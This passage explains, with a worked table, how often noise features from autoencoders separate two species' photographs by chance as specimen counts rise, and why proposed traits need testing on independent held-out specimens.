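All 35 would have the highest possible selectivity, and a person who looked through them would probably find at least one that resembled a trait. More specimens quickly reduce the number:

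| Specimens per species | Ways to distribute the highest ranks | Perfect features expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 924 | 35 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.18 |
| 11 | 705,432 | 0.05 |

With ten specimens per species, there is still about a 16% chance that at least one noise feature separates the two species perfectly. Many real features are zero in most photographs, and the resulting ties make perfect separation less likely than in this example. But researchers also search several autoencoders and many pairs of species, and are interested in features that separate a pair almost perfectly, which makes chance findings more likely.

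A second sample removes most of these accidents. The biologist now knows which species should have the higher values, so a noise feature has a 1 in 924 chance of separating six new specimens of each species in the same direction. On average, about 0.04 of the 35 features would pass. This works only if nobody uses the second sample to choose or adjust the rule. Someone who tries dozens of versions on it and keeps the best needs a third sample to test that version.

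Researchers therefore have to test a proposed trait on specimens that played no part in finding it, preferably from other sites and museums.
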